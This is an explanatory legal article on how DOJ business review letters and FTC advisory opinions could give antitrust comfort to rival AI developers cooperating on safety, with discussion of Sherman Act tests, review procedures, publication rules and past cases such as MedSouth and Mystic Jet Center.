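# Business review letters and advisory opinions as antitrust comfort for AI safety cooperation

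## Why agreements between rival AI firms raise antitrust risk, and what agency comfort is

A business review letter is the US Department of Justice's (DOJ) published answer to a firm or group of firms that describes a plan and asks whether the department would challenge it under the antitrust laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal agency that enforces those laws, answers similar requests with an advisory opinion. Both procedures are much older than the AI industry, but they have become relevant to it because the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete for the same customers and also say they want to work together on the dangers of their models. They might test one another's systems, share reports of accidents, or agree to stop work at some point. Agreements between competitors can draw antitrust scrutiny even when the motive is good, and Congress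 has passed no exemption for such safety cooperation, though Anthropic's chief executive asked the government for a narrow waiver in 2026.

### Section 1 and what counts as an agreement

The main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court long ago read the statute to forbid only unreasonable restraints. A literal reading would ban most commerce, since any contract restrains the people who sign it. The FTC's overview of the antitrust laws gives the example of two people forming a partnership, which restrains trade in some sense but is usually lawful.

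A Section 1 violation requires an agreement. A firm that decides alone to raise its price or shelve a product does not violate Section 1, even if its customers are worse off. The agreement can be written or spoken, or a court can infer it from what the firms did. The FTC gives the example of gasoline stations that all raise their prices at the same time. The stations may simply be responding to a jump in the price of crude oil, but if the operators talked to each other and settled on a common plan, they may have broken the law. An archived FTC guide, *Illegal Business Practices*, lists circumstantial evidence that can prove such a plan, including a meeting shortly before the change, telephone records, and one company signaling its intentions to another. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), which the Federalist Society summarizes, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must allege facts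 suggesting an actual conspiracy, beyond parallel conduct.

Signaling matters here because AI executives have publicly discussed slowing development. The FTC warns that a public invitation to coordinate can raise concerns, as when a company announces that it will end a price war if its rival does the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), by the antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead, quotes a similarly conditional statement from an Anthropic essay, in which the company expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A conditional offer is not yet an agreement, and this one concerned research rather than prices. Still, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, in September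 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow development. The subscribers point to the executives' public support for a slowdown, but under *Twombly* they will probably need more than similar public statements.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once there is an agreement, much depends on which of two tests a court applies. The U.S. Supreme Court described both in *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018), a case about the terms a card company imposed on merchants.

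A small group of agreements falls under the per se rule, which makes them illegal without any inquiry into their effects because such agreements nearly always reduce competition. The standard example is two gasoline stations that fix a price. They cannot defend themselves by showing that the price was fair or that it saved them from ruin. The FTC treats an agreement to restrict output as just as illegal as price fixing, since a smaller supply raises the price. It once challenged oil importers who jointly refused to bring lubricants into Puerto Rico, even though their aim was at least partly political, since they wanted the legislature to repeal an environmental fee.

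Most other agreements go through the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. In *American Express* the parties accepted a framework of three steps:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the agreement has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a procompetitive reason for the agreement.
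3. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the firms could reasonably have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

The FTC uses shared home listings as an example in its guidance on dealings among competitors. Real estate brokers who compete for clients pool their listings in one database, which greatly benefits buyers. The database's rules can still do harm, and the FTC has challenged rules that kept low-fee brokers' listings off popular home sale websites.

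The rule of reason is much better for a defendant than the per se rule, but it does not guarantee a win. In *National Collegiate Athletic Assn. v. Alston* (Willamette Law Online, 2021), a unanimous Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits that competing colleges had placed on education-related benefits for athletes, and the colleges' association lost.

Safety is a difficult defense under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". No court has yet decided whether AI safety can count as a benefit. Felstead takes the case as a warning that a court might refuse to count it at all, but also sees room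 for a different result because the harms feared from advanced AI are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the firms.

### Who can sue

Four kinds of plaintiff can bring a case over the same agreement, and if one decides not to, that decision does not generally bind the others.

The Antitrust Division of the Justice Department (the Division) brings civil suits and is the only one of the four that can prosecute under the Sherman Act. The maximum penalty is a $100 million fine for a corporation, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual. A court can raise the fine to twice the conspirators' gain or twice the victims' loss if either amount exceeds $100 million. Prosecutors normally bring criminal charges only for intentional and clear violations such as price fixing and bid rigging, so a criminal case over shared safety tests is very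 unlikely.

The FTC can challenge any Sherman Act violation under the FTC Act's ban on "unfair methods of competition," although it does not technically enforce the Sherman Act itself. According to the FTC's guide to the enforcers, it can take a case to an administrative law judge and obtain an order to stop the conduct, or in some circumstances go directly to federal court.

State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents or the state itself as a customer, and can also enforce their states' own antitrust laws. According to a manual chapter from the National Association of Attorneys General, NAAG (2021), they can seek both injunctions and damages for individual residents injured by a violation.

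Private plaintiffs file most antitrust suits. A business or consumer who wins collects three times the actual damages, plus attorneys' fees. According to a DOJ paper on private enforcement, Congress tripled damages to encourage injured parties to take on expensive cases and so act as "private attorneys general". For an AI developer with millions of paying subscribers, even a small alleged loss per person could become a large claim once tripled.

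### What AI firms would agree on

Nicholas Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, and again Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sets out the main forms that safety cooperation could take. Each asks competitors to hand something over or to give something up:

- Joint testing means that developers design and run safety tests together, or probe each other's models for dangerous behavior, and so give up some secrecy about how those models work and fail.
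- Incident sharing means telling competitors about accidents and near misses that a company might prefer to keep quiet.
- In an exchange of methods, developers pass on techniques for making models behave as intended, along with the measures they use to check the results, and lose whatever lead the research had given them.
- Pooled computing gives other firms access to expensive hardware for safety work, at the cost of capacity that the owner could have used for its own products.
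- Common standards for safety tests and for the management of models take away part of each firm's freedom to choose its own.
- A coordinated pause requires developers to halt or slow development or release, usually until they meet a safety condition, and so to give up output and sales.

The 2025 paper also includes the joint building of models for use in safety tests.

Felstead thinks that testing one another's models, sharing incident reports and building test models together are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. Problems are more likely to come from other information that firms share alongside the safety information, such as release dates and pricing plans. The FTC includes capacity and research plans among the topics that can draw scrutiny when competitors discuss them. A rival with access to an unreleased model could work out some of this information without being told.

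The coordinated pause is a much harder case. Felstead analyzes a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are notified and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once certain safety thresholds are met. The legal risk depends on how the firms bind themselves. If each developer decides alone, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract to pause looks like an output restriction and risks per se treatment. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are somewhat easier to defend, though one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's products. A pause required by statute would not violate antitrust law. Felstead points out that the commitments, notices and checks that would make a pause credible are also evidence that an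 agreement exists.

### Comfort on a scale of protection

Agency comfort is an agency's statement that it does not intend to challenge a described plan. It lowers the risk of enforcement but does not grant immunity. Business review letters and advisory opinions can both provide comfort, and the protection they offer is near the middle of the range.

Firms have the least antitrust comfort when they can rely only on the statutes and past court decisions. General guidelines offer more. The main example is the FTC and DOJ's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the agencies issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. A business review letter offers more comfort than guidelines, but less than two kinds of protection that only Congress can create. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) limits damages for certain joint ventures, and the Cybersecurity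 Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further by exempting exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law.

| Protection | What the firms get | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Their own lawyers' reading of the law | Any plaintiff can sue for any remedy |
| General guidelines | An account of how the agencies analyze collaborations | The same; guidelines do not bind the agencies |
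| Letter on one plan | The agency's stated intention toward that plan | States and private plaintiffs can still sue, and the agency can change its mind |
| Statute that limits damages | The rule of reason and, after notice to the agencies, actual rather than treble damages | Plaintiffs can still sue, for less money |
| Full exemption | Freedom from antitrust liability for the conduct it covers | Suits over anything outside its terms |

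A letter differs from guidelines mostly in being more precise. Both express an agency's views, but the letter applies them to the facts of one plan. A statute changes what a court can do to the firms. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, writing from private practice, argues that the existing routes offer different degrees of protection and leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

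### The chilling argument

The usual explanation for why firms want comfort, even though most safety cooperation is probably lawful, is that uncertainty deters them. A developer cannot know in advance how an enforcer will see a plan, and an investigation is expensive and can damage its reputation even when no action follows. Much of the benefit of safer models also goes to people outside the firm. A cautious legal department therefore advises against the plan, and useful cooperation never happens. Felstead makes this argument while conceding that most such projects would probably survive a challenge. The two agencies accepted a version of it in the preamble to their 2000 guidelines, where they wrote that a perception of hostility may deter good collaborations. They added that they had brought relatively few civil cases against collaborations in the previous two decades, which suggests that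 firms can fear enforcement more than its frequency warrants.

Direct evidence that antitrust concerns deter AI firms from cooperating is thin, and much of it comes from the firms themselves. Anthropic told a federal agency in 2024 that clarity on antitrust "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that employees of some leading developers, speaking off the record, often cite their in-house lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for the lack of cooperation. These accounts are better evidence than public statements, but outsiders can't check them. The same article quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that company lawyers would block significant contact between ordinary employees of rival firms. The analysis doesn't show whether the lawyers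 did so.

Some of the evidence is also counted twice. In 2026, the International Center for Law & Economics told the agencies that uncertainty was holding back AI firms, citing both Anthropic's statement and Felstead's March article, which quotes the same statement. The article's closest example to a concrete case is a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on the market. Felstead speculates that fear of scrutiny may have been the reason.

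The firms also benefit if people believe that antitrust law keeps them from cooperating. It gives them a respectable excuse not to cooperate, and an exemption could be worth a lot to them for reasons unrelated to safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Rivalry may also explain much of the reluctance. Fortune (2026) questioned how much OpenAI and Anthropic would cooperate when their leaders get along so badly and compete so fiercely.

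Some rival AI firms have cooperated despite antitrust worries. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes the three companies sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to catch Chinese competitors who extract results from their models. That work protects their revenue, which suggests that antitrust worries are easier to overcome when cooperation is profitable. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief said in September 2026 that the company had been working with the other two on safety for several weeks.

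Still, the legal risk is real. In April 2026 the Division's acting head, Omeed Assefi, said the office talks "every single day" about keeping AI companies from breaking the law through information sharing and collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026), and the subscribers' lawsuit followed five months later. Uncertainty therefore probably discourages some lawful projects, particularly those that involve unreleased models, without stopping cooperation altogether. This chilling argument applies less well to a coordinated pause. A lawyer who advises against signing an agreement to pause may be reading Section 1 correctly, in which case the obstacle is the law itself rather than doubt about how the agencies will apply it.

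## How the Justice Department issues a business review letter

The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedure for requesting a business review letter at 28 C.F.R. § 50.6. The section begins by stating that the Justice Department has no authority to give advisory opinions to private parties. The Antitrust Division therefore tells a requester only whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, not whether the plan is legal.

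The business review rule was last revised on March 1, 1977, according to the July 13, 2026 version of *Part 50—Statements of Policy* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The wording is the same as in the 2010 printed edition of the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division business review procedure*. The Department's *28 CFR Section 50.6* web page has a later date, September 22, 2026, but agencies redate web pages for many reasons, and there is no sign that the text changed.

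### Origin in the railroad releases

The procedure grew out of "railroad release" letters. The Antitrust Division issued the first of them in 1939, according to the 2008 edition of the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Manual*. The Division reviewed a firm's plan and stated whether it would forgo criminal proceedings if the firm went ahead. A release did not rule out a civil suit.

Later the Division also began to offer "merger clearance", telling companies that wanted to merge whether it intended to challenge the deal. In 1968 it turned these practices into a written procedure, which it revised in 1973 and 1977.

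By then merger clearance had lost most of its purpose, because the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to large mergers to notify the Division and the FTC before closing. By 2008 the Division's policy was to refuse to review proposed mergers, apart from a very limited number in health care. The procedure now mainly covers agreements between firms that remain separate, which is what most safety cooperation would involve. Requesting a review doesn't excuse anyone from the 1976 act, so developers who formed a large enough joint venture would still have to file the merger notice.

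### Who can ask, and about what

The rule does not restrict requests by industry, size or nationality, and the plan can involve domestic or foreign commerce. The requester writes to the Assistant Attorney General, who heads the Division. The Division can refuse to consider any request, and the rule does not require it to give a reason.

A letter applies only to parties that joined in the request, which complicates any plan with open membership. If OpenAI and Anthropic obtained a letter on joint testing and Google joined the tests a year later, the letter would not apply to Google. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could presumably submit a request on behalf of its members, but it would be safer for each developer to join the request by name.

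The Division considers only proposed conduct. According to the Department of Justice's manual, the Division most often refuses requests because the conduct is already under way. The rule gives no reason for the restriction, but a likely one is that firms already carrying out a plan may have broken the law, and a favorable letter would come close to pardoning conduct the Division had not investigated. According to the manual, early requests also let the Division learn of questionable plans before they take effect and look into them quickly.

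Under this restriction, the Division would probably refuse to review the work that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do together on model copying or safety. It could consider a new stage of that work, such as an exchange of reports on unreleased models, but the firms would have to wait for its answer before starting. If they started early, the plan would become ongoing conduct and they could lose the review.

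If a plan needs a regulator's approval, the Division will normally wait for the regulator to decide first. It makes an exception if waiting would put exceptional and unnecessary burdens on the requester, or if the regulator asks the firms to seek a review.

### What the requester must disclose

The eCFR text requires requesters to make "full and true disclosure" by sending all relevant data, including background information, complete copies of the operative documents and detailed statements of any related oral understandings. Disclosing oral understandings could be uncomfortable for AI developers. For example, if two chief executives had agreed over dinner that neither would release a new model during a joint test, they would have to send the Department a written statement of that agreement.

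The Division can then ask for any other information it wants. A requester who answers a question by telephone must promptly confirm the answer in writing. The Division also investigates independently, as much as it thinks appropriate, so it does not have to rely on the requester's account of how the market works.

Joint ventures and information exchanges have been two of the most frequent subjects of review, and first submissions often left out facts the Division needed. In 1992 the Department therefore began a pilot program with a standard list of materials for each subject. Firms that send everything on the list at the start, and state in writing that they have searched for it in good faith, can expect a faster answer. The lists, which are in the Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?*, are optional but give a good idea of what the Division wants to know.

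For a joint venture, the Division asks who will participate and what each will contribute. It also asks for the market shares or capacities of every firm in the market, the ten largest customers, and the names of firms that could enter within a year or two. It asks about any limits on the participants' freedom to compete with the venture and any restrictions on information flowing from the venture to its owners. The participants must submit the venture's business plans. They must also submit their own plans from the two years before the venture's formation for any product it will offer.

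The list for information exchanges fits incident sharing more closely. Requesters must describe:

- the type of information, how recent it is and how specific
- the method of exchange
- the market, including how firms in it usually set prices and how much outsiders can already learn about it
- competitors that will not take part, and how important they are
- any safeguards that will keep one firm's information from reaching its competitors
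- the benefits that the firms expect.

They also have to supply a sample of everything they intend to exchange. Developers who wanted to share "safety incidents" would need to show the Division a sample report rather than work out the details later. The Division could then see whether the report gave away a release date or the size of a training run.

Both lists also include documents that discuss whether the plan is legal under the antitrust laws. Taken literally, this could cover memos from the companies' own lawyers, which are normally privileged. Neither list exempts them, so a careful requester would want to settle whether they must be submitted before using the faster route.

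### How the Division handles a request

The Division's Office of Operations logs the request and passes it to the staff who will handle it. The staff must then obtain authority for a preliminary investigation, as they would after a complaint. The Division must also clear the matter with the FTC before the review, so that the two agencies avoid investigating the same conduct twice. Until the staff have their authority, they may contact only the requester and other federal agencies. Afterward they can contact others, which could include customers and competitors.

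An economist normally works on the request too. The staff write a recommendation and a draft letter, the head of their section adds a recommendation, and these documents go back to the Office of Operations. The Assistant Attorney General, or an acting one, signs the final letter.

A request for comfort therefore opens an investigation of the company that makes it. The company can withdraw the request at any time, but the Division may still comment on the plan, take action against it, or keep the documents and use them "for all governmental purposes". A company with something to hide thus has good reason not to ask, and even an innocent one may hesitate to send its business plans to a prosecutor.

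A requester may rely only on a written letter signed by the Assistant Attorney General or a delegate, not on oral assurances from any official. If the Division receives the documents and does nothing, it remains free to act later. AI executives who describe a safety plan to senior officials in a meeting and hear no objection are therefore in the same legal position as before.

### The three answers

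Under the rule, the Division may respond to a request by stating its present intention, declining to do so, or taking any other position it considers appropriate. In practice, requesters generally receive one of three answers, according to the Department of Justice's manual.

The favorable answer is that the Department does not at present intend to bring an enforcement action against the plan. It says "at present" because the Division can change its mind. In August 2026 the Division withdrew its 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on shareholder votes, on the ground that the letter no longer reflected the firm's business, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026).

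The Department may also review a request and then decline to state its intentions. A suit remains possible, as it was before the firms asked, but they have now disclosed the plan to the government and, as a rule, to the public. The Department can also refuse to consider a request at all, usually because the request did not qualify.

The wording of an unfavorable answer has softened over time. An older Department of Justice introduction to the procedure describes it as a statement of the Department's clear intention to sue if the firms go ahead. Under the 2008 manual, the Department says only that it "cannot state that it would not challenge" the plan. The manual explains that a lawsuit could consume a lot of resources, so the Antitrust Division does not want to commit itself to one in a letter. The Division also can't be sure that it would sue until it has done a full investigation, which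 a business review is not. Lawyers nevertheless read this wording as a refusal. The manual treats it as a sign that a challenge is probable, and a developer who received it would be reckless to go ahead with the same plan.

A requester who dislikes the Division's answer has little recourse in court. The manual records only one attempt to challenge a decision, by the poultry company Holly Farms, which wanted to join the National Broiler Marketing Association. When the Division declined to say that it would not sue if the company joined, Holly Farms asked a federal court in North Carolina to review the decision. The court dismissed the case in 1973 because the Attorney General decides whether to bring antitrust suits. The judge suggested that the result might be different for a firm that had relied on an earlier ruling and now faced prosecution for something it was already doing. That exception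 would not help most requesters, since the Division reviews only plans.

### What becomes public, and when

The Division publishes its answers, and this is probably the feature of the procedure that would trouble AI developers most. The rule has a different timetable for each kind of paper:

| Papers | When the public can see them |
|---|---|
| The request and the Division's answer | As soon as the Division notifies the requester |
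| Supporting documents and data | The same day or within 30 days after |
| Parts that the Department agrees to hold back | After the period of delay it has allowed |

The Division keeps the file of supporting material open for one year, then closes it and returns or disposes of the documents. It posts the request and its answer on its website, usually with a press release, and both remain public for much longer. The archived 2020 version of the Department of Justice's *Business Reviews* page lists letters back to 1991 and indexes back to 1968.

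The timetable for publication starts only when the Division acts on the request. The rule does not require it to publish anything before then, so rivals and journalists may not learn that a request is pending. A requester who expects an unfavorable answer can withdraw the request and, it seems, keep the matter out of the public file. An answer that declines to state an enforcement intention still counts as action, and the Division publishes it with the request.

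A requester that wants material kept confidential must ask before it goes into the public file. The requester must identify the exact documents or passages, state the minimum time they need to be withheld, and show good cause, including that disclosure would harm its operations or its relationships with customers, employees, suppliers, investors or competitors. The Department makes the final decision.

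The rule provides only for delaying disclosure, but according to the manual, the Division generally withholds confidential commercial or financial information. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, also exempts such information from compulsory release. As of 2008, however, no court had considered how the amended act applies to papers from a business review.

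These standards suit trade secrets better than dangerous knowledge. Suppose a request for review of a joint testing plan described a way to make a model help with a biological weapon. The test in the rule is harm to the requester, but the obvious reason to keep that passage secret is the danger to the public. The developer could argue that publication would damage its operations too, or it could cite the final clause on publicity, which makes disclosure subject to statutes, executive orders and "the national interest". It would be better to leave the technical details out, if the Division agreed that it could judge the effect on competition without them.

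### How often firms have asked, and how long they waited

The Division issued more than 150 business review letters between 1991 and 2021, according to Morrison Foerster's July 2026 client note, *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* That is about five a year for the whole American economy. From 2009 to 2019 it received fewer than five requests a year. In 2020, as companies responded to COVID-19, it issued nine letters, some on a much faster timetable. The program then went dormant until the Division revived it in July 2026.

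Firms may have made few requests because the disclosure is burdensome and the answer is public. For most of those years they could also consult the 2000 Guidelines, which were free and didn't require them to tell the government anything. The low number of requests therefore doesn't prove that few firms were uncertain, and the figures don't include plans that firms abandoned without asking.

Answers generally took three to six months, according to Morrison Foerster. As of 2008, the Division aimed to answer within 90 days unless there were unusual circumstances, or within 30 business days for a request about export trade. The Department promises to try its best to finish in 60 to 90 days when a request about a joint venture or information exchange includes all the listed materials. It describes these periods as targets rather than deadlines.

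The official periods and the law firm's figure can be reconciled because the Division's 90 days begin only once it has all the information it needs. A requester who sends an incomplete file, or takes weeks to answer a follow-up question, can wait much longer even if the Division meets its goal. A wait of a few months may be acceptable for a permanent arrangement such as incident sharing, but it is too long for two developers who want to test a particular model before its release next month. They would do better to ask once for a review of a general testing program that covers future models.

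### An ordinary case: two companies at a Connecticut airport

A January 2013 letter is a small-scale example of the procedure. It concerned Columbia Fuel Services and Lanmar Aviation, two fixed-base operators at the Groton-New London Airport in Connecticut. Fixed-base operators sell fuel to private aircraft, rent out hangars and offices, and provide services such as baggage handling and flight planning. The two companies wanted to combine their fuel and hangar resources in a joint venture called Mystic Jet Center.

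On its face, the plan was alarming. The two companies were the only providers of flight support services at the airport, according to a Department of Justice press release, so the venture would end all competition between providers there. Columbia Fuel Services' *Request For Business Review Letter & Merger Clearance* (2012), dated October 11, states that each company had operated at a significant net loss for many years. Losses would not excuse price fixing, but they are more relevant in a review of a joint venture because they may suggest that the airport could not support two separate operators for much longer.

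The companies conceded that Mystic Jet Center would be the only operator at the airport but said it would not be an exclusive one, according to *Flight support providers won't face antitrust challenge for joint Groton venture* in The Day, the local newspaper. The distinction suggests that another company could still set up there. The companies' main argument was that competitive pressure "from several sources" would prevent the venture from charging more than a competitive price. One likely source is other airports, since the owner of a private plane can often land and refuel elsewhere.

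The Department of Justice's reply, *Columbia Fuel Services, Inc. and Lanmar Aviation, Inc. Business Review Request* (2013), is dated January 2, 83 days after the date of the companies' request. Renata Hesse, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, wrote that the venture did not appear likely to produce anticompetitive effects and that the Division had no present intention to challenge it.

The reasoning matches the first step of the rule of reason, which concerns harm to competition. The test is whether the venture could use its position to raise prices or worsen service, which the number of firms left at one airport does not settle. It probably couldn't if customers can go elsewhere or a new operator can move in. A challenge would then fail before the companies had to prove that their venture had any benefits.

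The Division said its conclusion was "based on parties' representations", meaning what Columbia and Lanmar had told it. If the two companies had also secretly agreed to keep any newcomer out of the airport, the Division would not have assessed their real plan, and they could not have relied on its letter.

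## How FTC advisory opinions work and where they differ

The FTC has offered advisory opinions since June 1962, when it adopted rules meant to steer companies away from illegal conduct before it had to sue them. Like a business review letter, a typical opinion states what the agency intends to do about a plan and does not rule on whether the plan is legal (Parisi, 2025, *Unlocking the Federal Trade Commission's Advisory Opinions*). The main difference is that either the Commission or its staff can answer a request, and the two kinds of answer do not protect the requester equally.

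### When the Commission answers and when staff do

Under the FTC's current rules (16 C.F.R. §§ 1.1–1.4), the Commission itself will consider a request that raises "a substantial or novel question of fact or law" on which neither it nor the courts have set a clear precedent, or one where the subject and the publication of its advice are of significant public interest. It answers such requests only "where practicable". Staff may answer when a Commission opinion is not warranted.

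AI developers could make a good case for a Commission opinion on either ground, because the law on safety as a defense is unsettled and the public interest in safety is clear. Parisi complains that the FTC has never defined "significant public interest", which leaves it largely free to accept or reject requests as it likes.

Commission opinions are hard to get. The FTC antitrust staff's 2011 *Guidance From the Bureau of Competition* warns that most opinions come from staff, even when the requester asks for one from the Commission. A Commission opinion also needs the votes of a majority of the commissioners. In 2004, the Commission issued one to the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb on a patent settlement with its competitor Teva, which is listed in *Topic and Yearly Indices of Health Care Antitrust Advisory Opinions* (Albert, Monahan and Peay, 2025).

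### Requests the FTC will refuse

The FTC does not answer hypothetical questions. Firms must submit a plan definite enough for staff to evaluate, but they must not have started carrying it out. If a request describes ongoing conduct that raises competition concerns, staff will refuse to consider it and may open an investigation. While they wait, firms can work out how a joint program would run and discuss it with likely customers, provided they do not agree on prices or other terms that each would normally set alone. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic could draft a testing protocol before the FTC answered, but they should not begin exchanging unreleased models.

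The rules also list two situations in which a request is ordinarily inappropriate:

- An investigation already covers the plan or one very much like it, or such a plan is or was at issue in a proceeding that involves the FTC or another government agency.
- Staff could not reach an informed opinion at all, or could do so only after extensive investigation, clinical study, testing or collateral inquiry.

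The need for extensive inquiry could be a serious obstacle for AI firms. FTC staff do not routinely check a requester's facts, and they cannot compel anyone else to supply information for an opinion. The 2011 guidance therefore recommends the procedure for plans whose legality is unlikely to depend on market power. A plan among the leading AI developers would raise the question of market power, and staff would first have to decide what market the developers compete in.

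Even if FTC staff cannot predict how a plan would fare under the rule of reason, they may be able to tell the requester whether it would fall under the per se rule. That narrower answer would still be useful for a joint testing program.

### Filing a request and withdrawing it

The requester writes to the Secretary of the Commission, states the question and the legal provision it arises under, names the companies involved, and gives all the facts it considers material. The FTC charges no fee. Staff are willing to discuss a plan informally beforehand and may read a draft of the request. Some opinions have taken only weeks, but several months is more typical.

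The FTC publishes the request and its advice immediately after the requester receives the advice, subject to legal limits on disclosure. A requester who wants some material kept confidential must ask separately and file a redacted public version.

Withdrawing a request is harder at the FTC than at the Justice Department, where a requester can withdraw at any time. The FTC will consider a withdrawal relatively early in its review, but may refuse one later, once staff have put substantial work into the request and believe the opinion would educate the industry. It generally refuses if the requester's only reason is that it expects an unfavorable opinion. Developers who asked about a coordinated pause and then sensed that staff disliked it might be unable to stop the FTC from publishing its objections, so they would be wise to talk informally with staff before filing a request.

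### What happens if the FTC changes its mind

The Commission can rescind or revoke its own opinion when the public interest requires, but it must notify the requester. Under its rules, the Commission will not proceed against the requester for what it did in good faith reliance on the opinion, as long as the requester presented all the relevant facts fully and accurately and stops the conduct promptly after the notice.

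Suppose two developers exchange incident reports for two years under an FTC advisory opinion, and the FTC then revokes the opinion. If they described the exchange honestly and end it promptly, the FTC cannot bring a case over those two years. It can sue if they continue. This protection covers only FTC enforcement, so private parties and states can still sue.

Staff advice comes with no such promise. The Commission can rescind it and, where appropriate, start an enforcement proceeding, and the rules do not exempt conduct before the rescission. If the same two developers had only a staff opinion, the Commission could still challenge their two years of exchanges. Section 1.3 limits the reliance rule to advice from the Commission, although Parisi describes the rule as if it covered advisory opinions in general.

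This gap is probably narrower in practice, because bringing a case against a firm that had honestly followed staff advice would embarrass the FTC and discourage others from seeking advice. But a requester must still rely on the agency's restraint. When FTC staff issued an opinion to a group of Pennsylvania doctors in 2021, the public notice stated that the Commission had neither reviewed nor approved it.

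Both kinds of opinion also depend on the facts in the request. According to the 2011 guidance, an opinion will probably stop applying if the plan operates materially differently from how the requester described it. AI developers would have to write their description broadly enough to cover several generations of models, but specifically enough for staff to assess.

### MedSouth: a staff opinion and its follow-up

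A 2002 opinion on MedSouth, a Denver doctors' network, shows how much FTC staff can approve and how firmly they can attach conditions. MedSouth was a for-profit company owned by its members' practices. It had about 432 physician members in 216 practices in south Denver, and many of these physicians competed with one another. Insurers had paid them a fixed amount per patient, but those contracts had ended, and MedSouth wanted to negotiate fees for each service on behalf of all its members.

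Competing doctors who jointly negotiate prices normally break the per se rule. MedSouth argued in its defense that its members would also combine part of their medical work. They would share patient records through one computer system and follow common treatment protocols for 80 to 90 percent of the diagnoses prevalent in their practices. The network would measure each doctor against set goals and could expel those who did not meet them.

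MedSouth's lawyer sent the request on June 1, 2001, according to Medical Economics, and FTC staff answered almost nine months later, on February 19, 2002. In policy statements from the 1990s, the FTC had committed to answering health care requests like this one within 90 or 120 days, but the period began only once it had all the necessary information.

In the letter, FTC staff assessed the parts of the plan separately. Sharing patient records and adopting sound treatment guidelines would not normally raise serious concerns. Joint price negotiation did, and the crucial question was whether the doctors needed it to make the rest of the program work. Staff concluded that they did, because the benefits came from doctors referring patients to one another and following the same standards, and doctors who negotiated alone could not count on the others being in the same insurance plans. Staff therefore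 applied the rule of reason.

FTC staff remained worried about MedSouth's market power. Its members included 51 percent of the internists at one local hospital and at least half of the specialists in 19 other fields there. Patients were unwilling to travel farther into Denver, and some practices were already closed to new patients. An insurer might have had little choice but to pay whatever the group demanded. Staff also feared that the fees MedSouth negotiated could become a reference point for doctors who wanted to collude on their individual contracts.

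MedSouth's assurance that the network would not be exclusive was decisive. An insurer that did not want the package could contract with any member individually, and MedSouth's lawyers would warn members not to agree among themselves to refuse such contracts. Staff accepted this assurance and said they would not recommend a challenge, but would monitor the network. They would probably recommend enforcement if its members used their collective power to force insurers to deal with the group or pay more, unless substantial benefits outweighed the harm.

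In a second letter, dated June 18, 2007, FTC staff found no reason to rescind or modify their earlier view of MedSouth, according to Mintz Levin's *FTC Staff Takes Positive Second Look at MedSouth's Clinical Integration*. By then MedSouth had shrunk to 280 physicians and had protocols for 60 major diseases, according to slides from an FTC workshop. The drop in membership helped its legal position, since staff had written in 2002 that a much smaller membership would reduce the danger to competition.

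MedSouth also became a model for others. By February 2013, the FTC had issued five opinions on such networks, four of them favorable, according to the National Law Review. MedSouth is most useful to AI developers for how staff separated the cooperation from the restriction on competition. A plan to share safety findings might pass easily by itself, while a promise not to release a model until a competitor's model had passed a test would need its own justification.

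### How often the FTC gives opinions

The FTC appears to have issued only one competition advisory opinion since the start of 2020. It went to Doylestown Health Physicians on September 2, 2021, and concerned the doctors' plan to sell discounted drugs and medical devices to their affiliated hospital. Staff advised that an exemption for nonprofit institutions covered the sales. The opinion did not address cooperation between competitors.

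The FTC's list of advisory opinions of all kinds has 387 entries, and most of the recent ones concern consumer rules, such as those for funeral homes. The agency's indexes could be missing a newer competition opinion, but the FTC normally announces its opinions.

Parisi counted 134 competition opinions on the FTC's website as of December 2024, of which 119 concerned health care. The other 15 dated from 1984 to 2013 and covered industries from petroleum to online advertising. The total is not far below the Justice Department's for 1991 to 2021, but the FTC's procedure has hardly been used outside health care.

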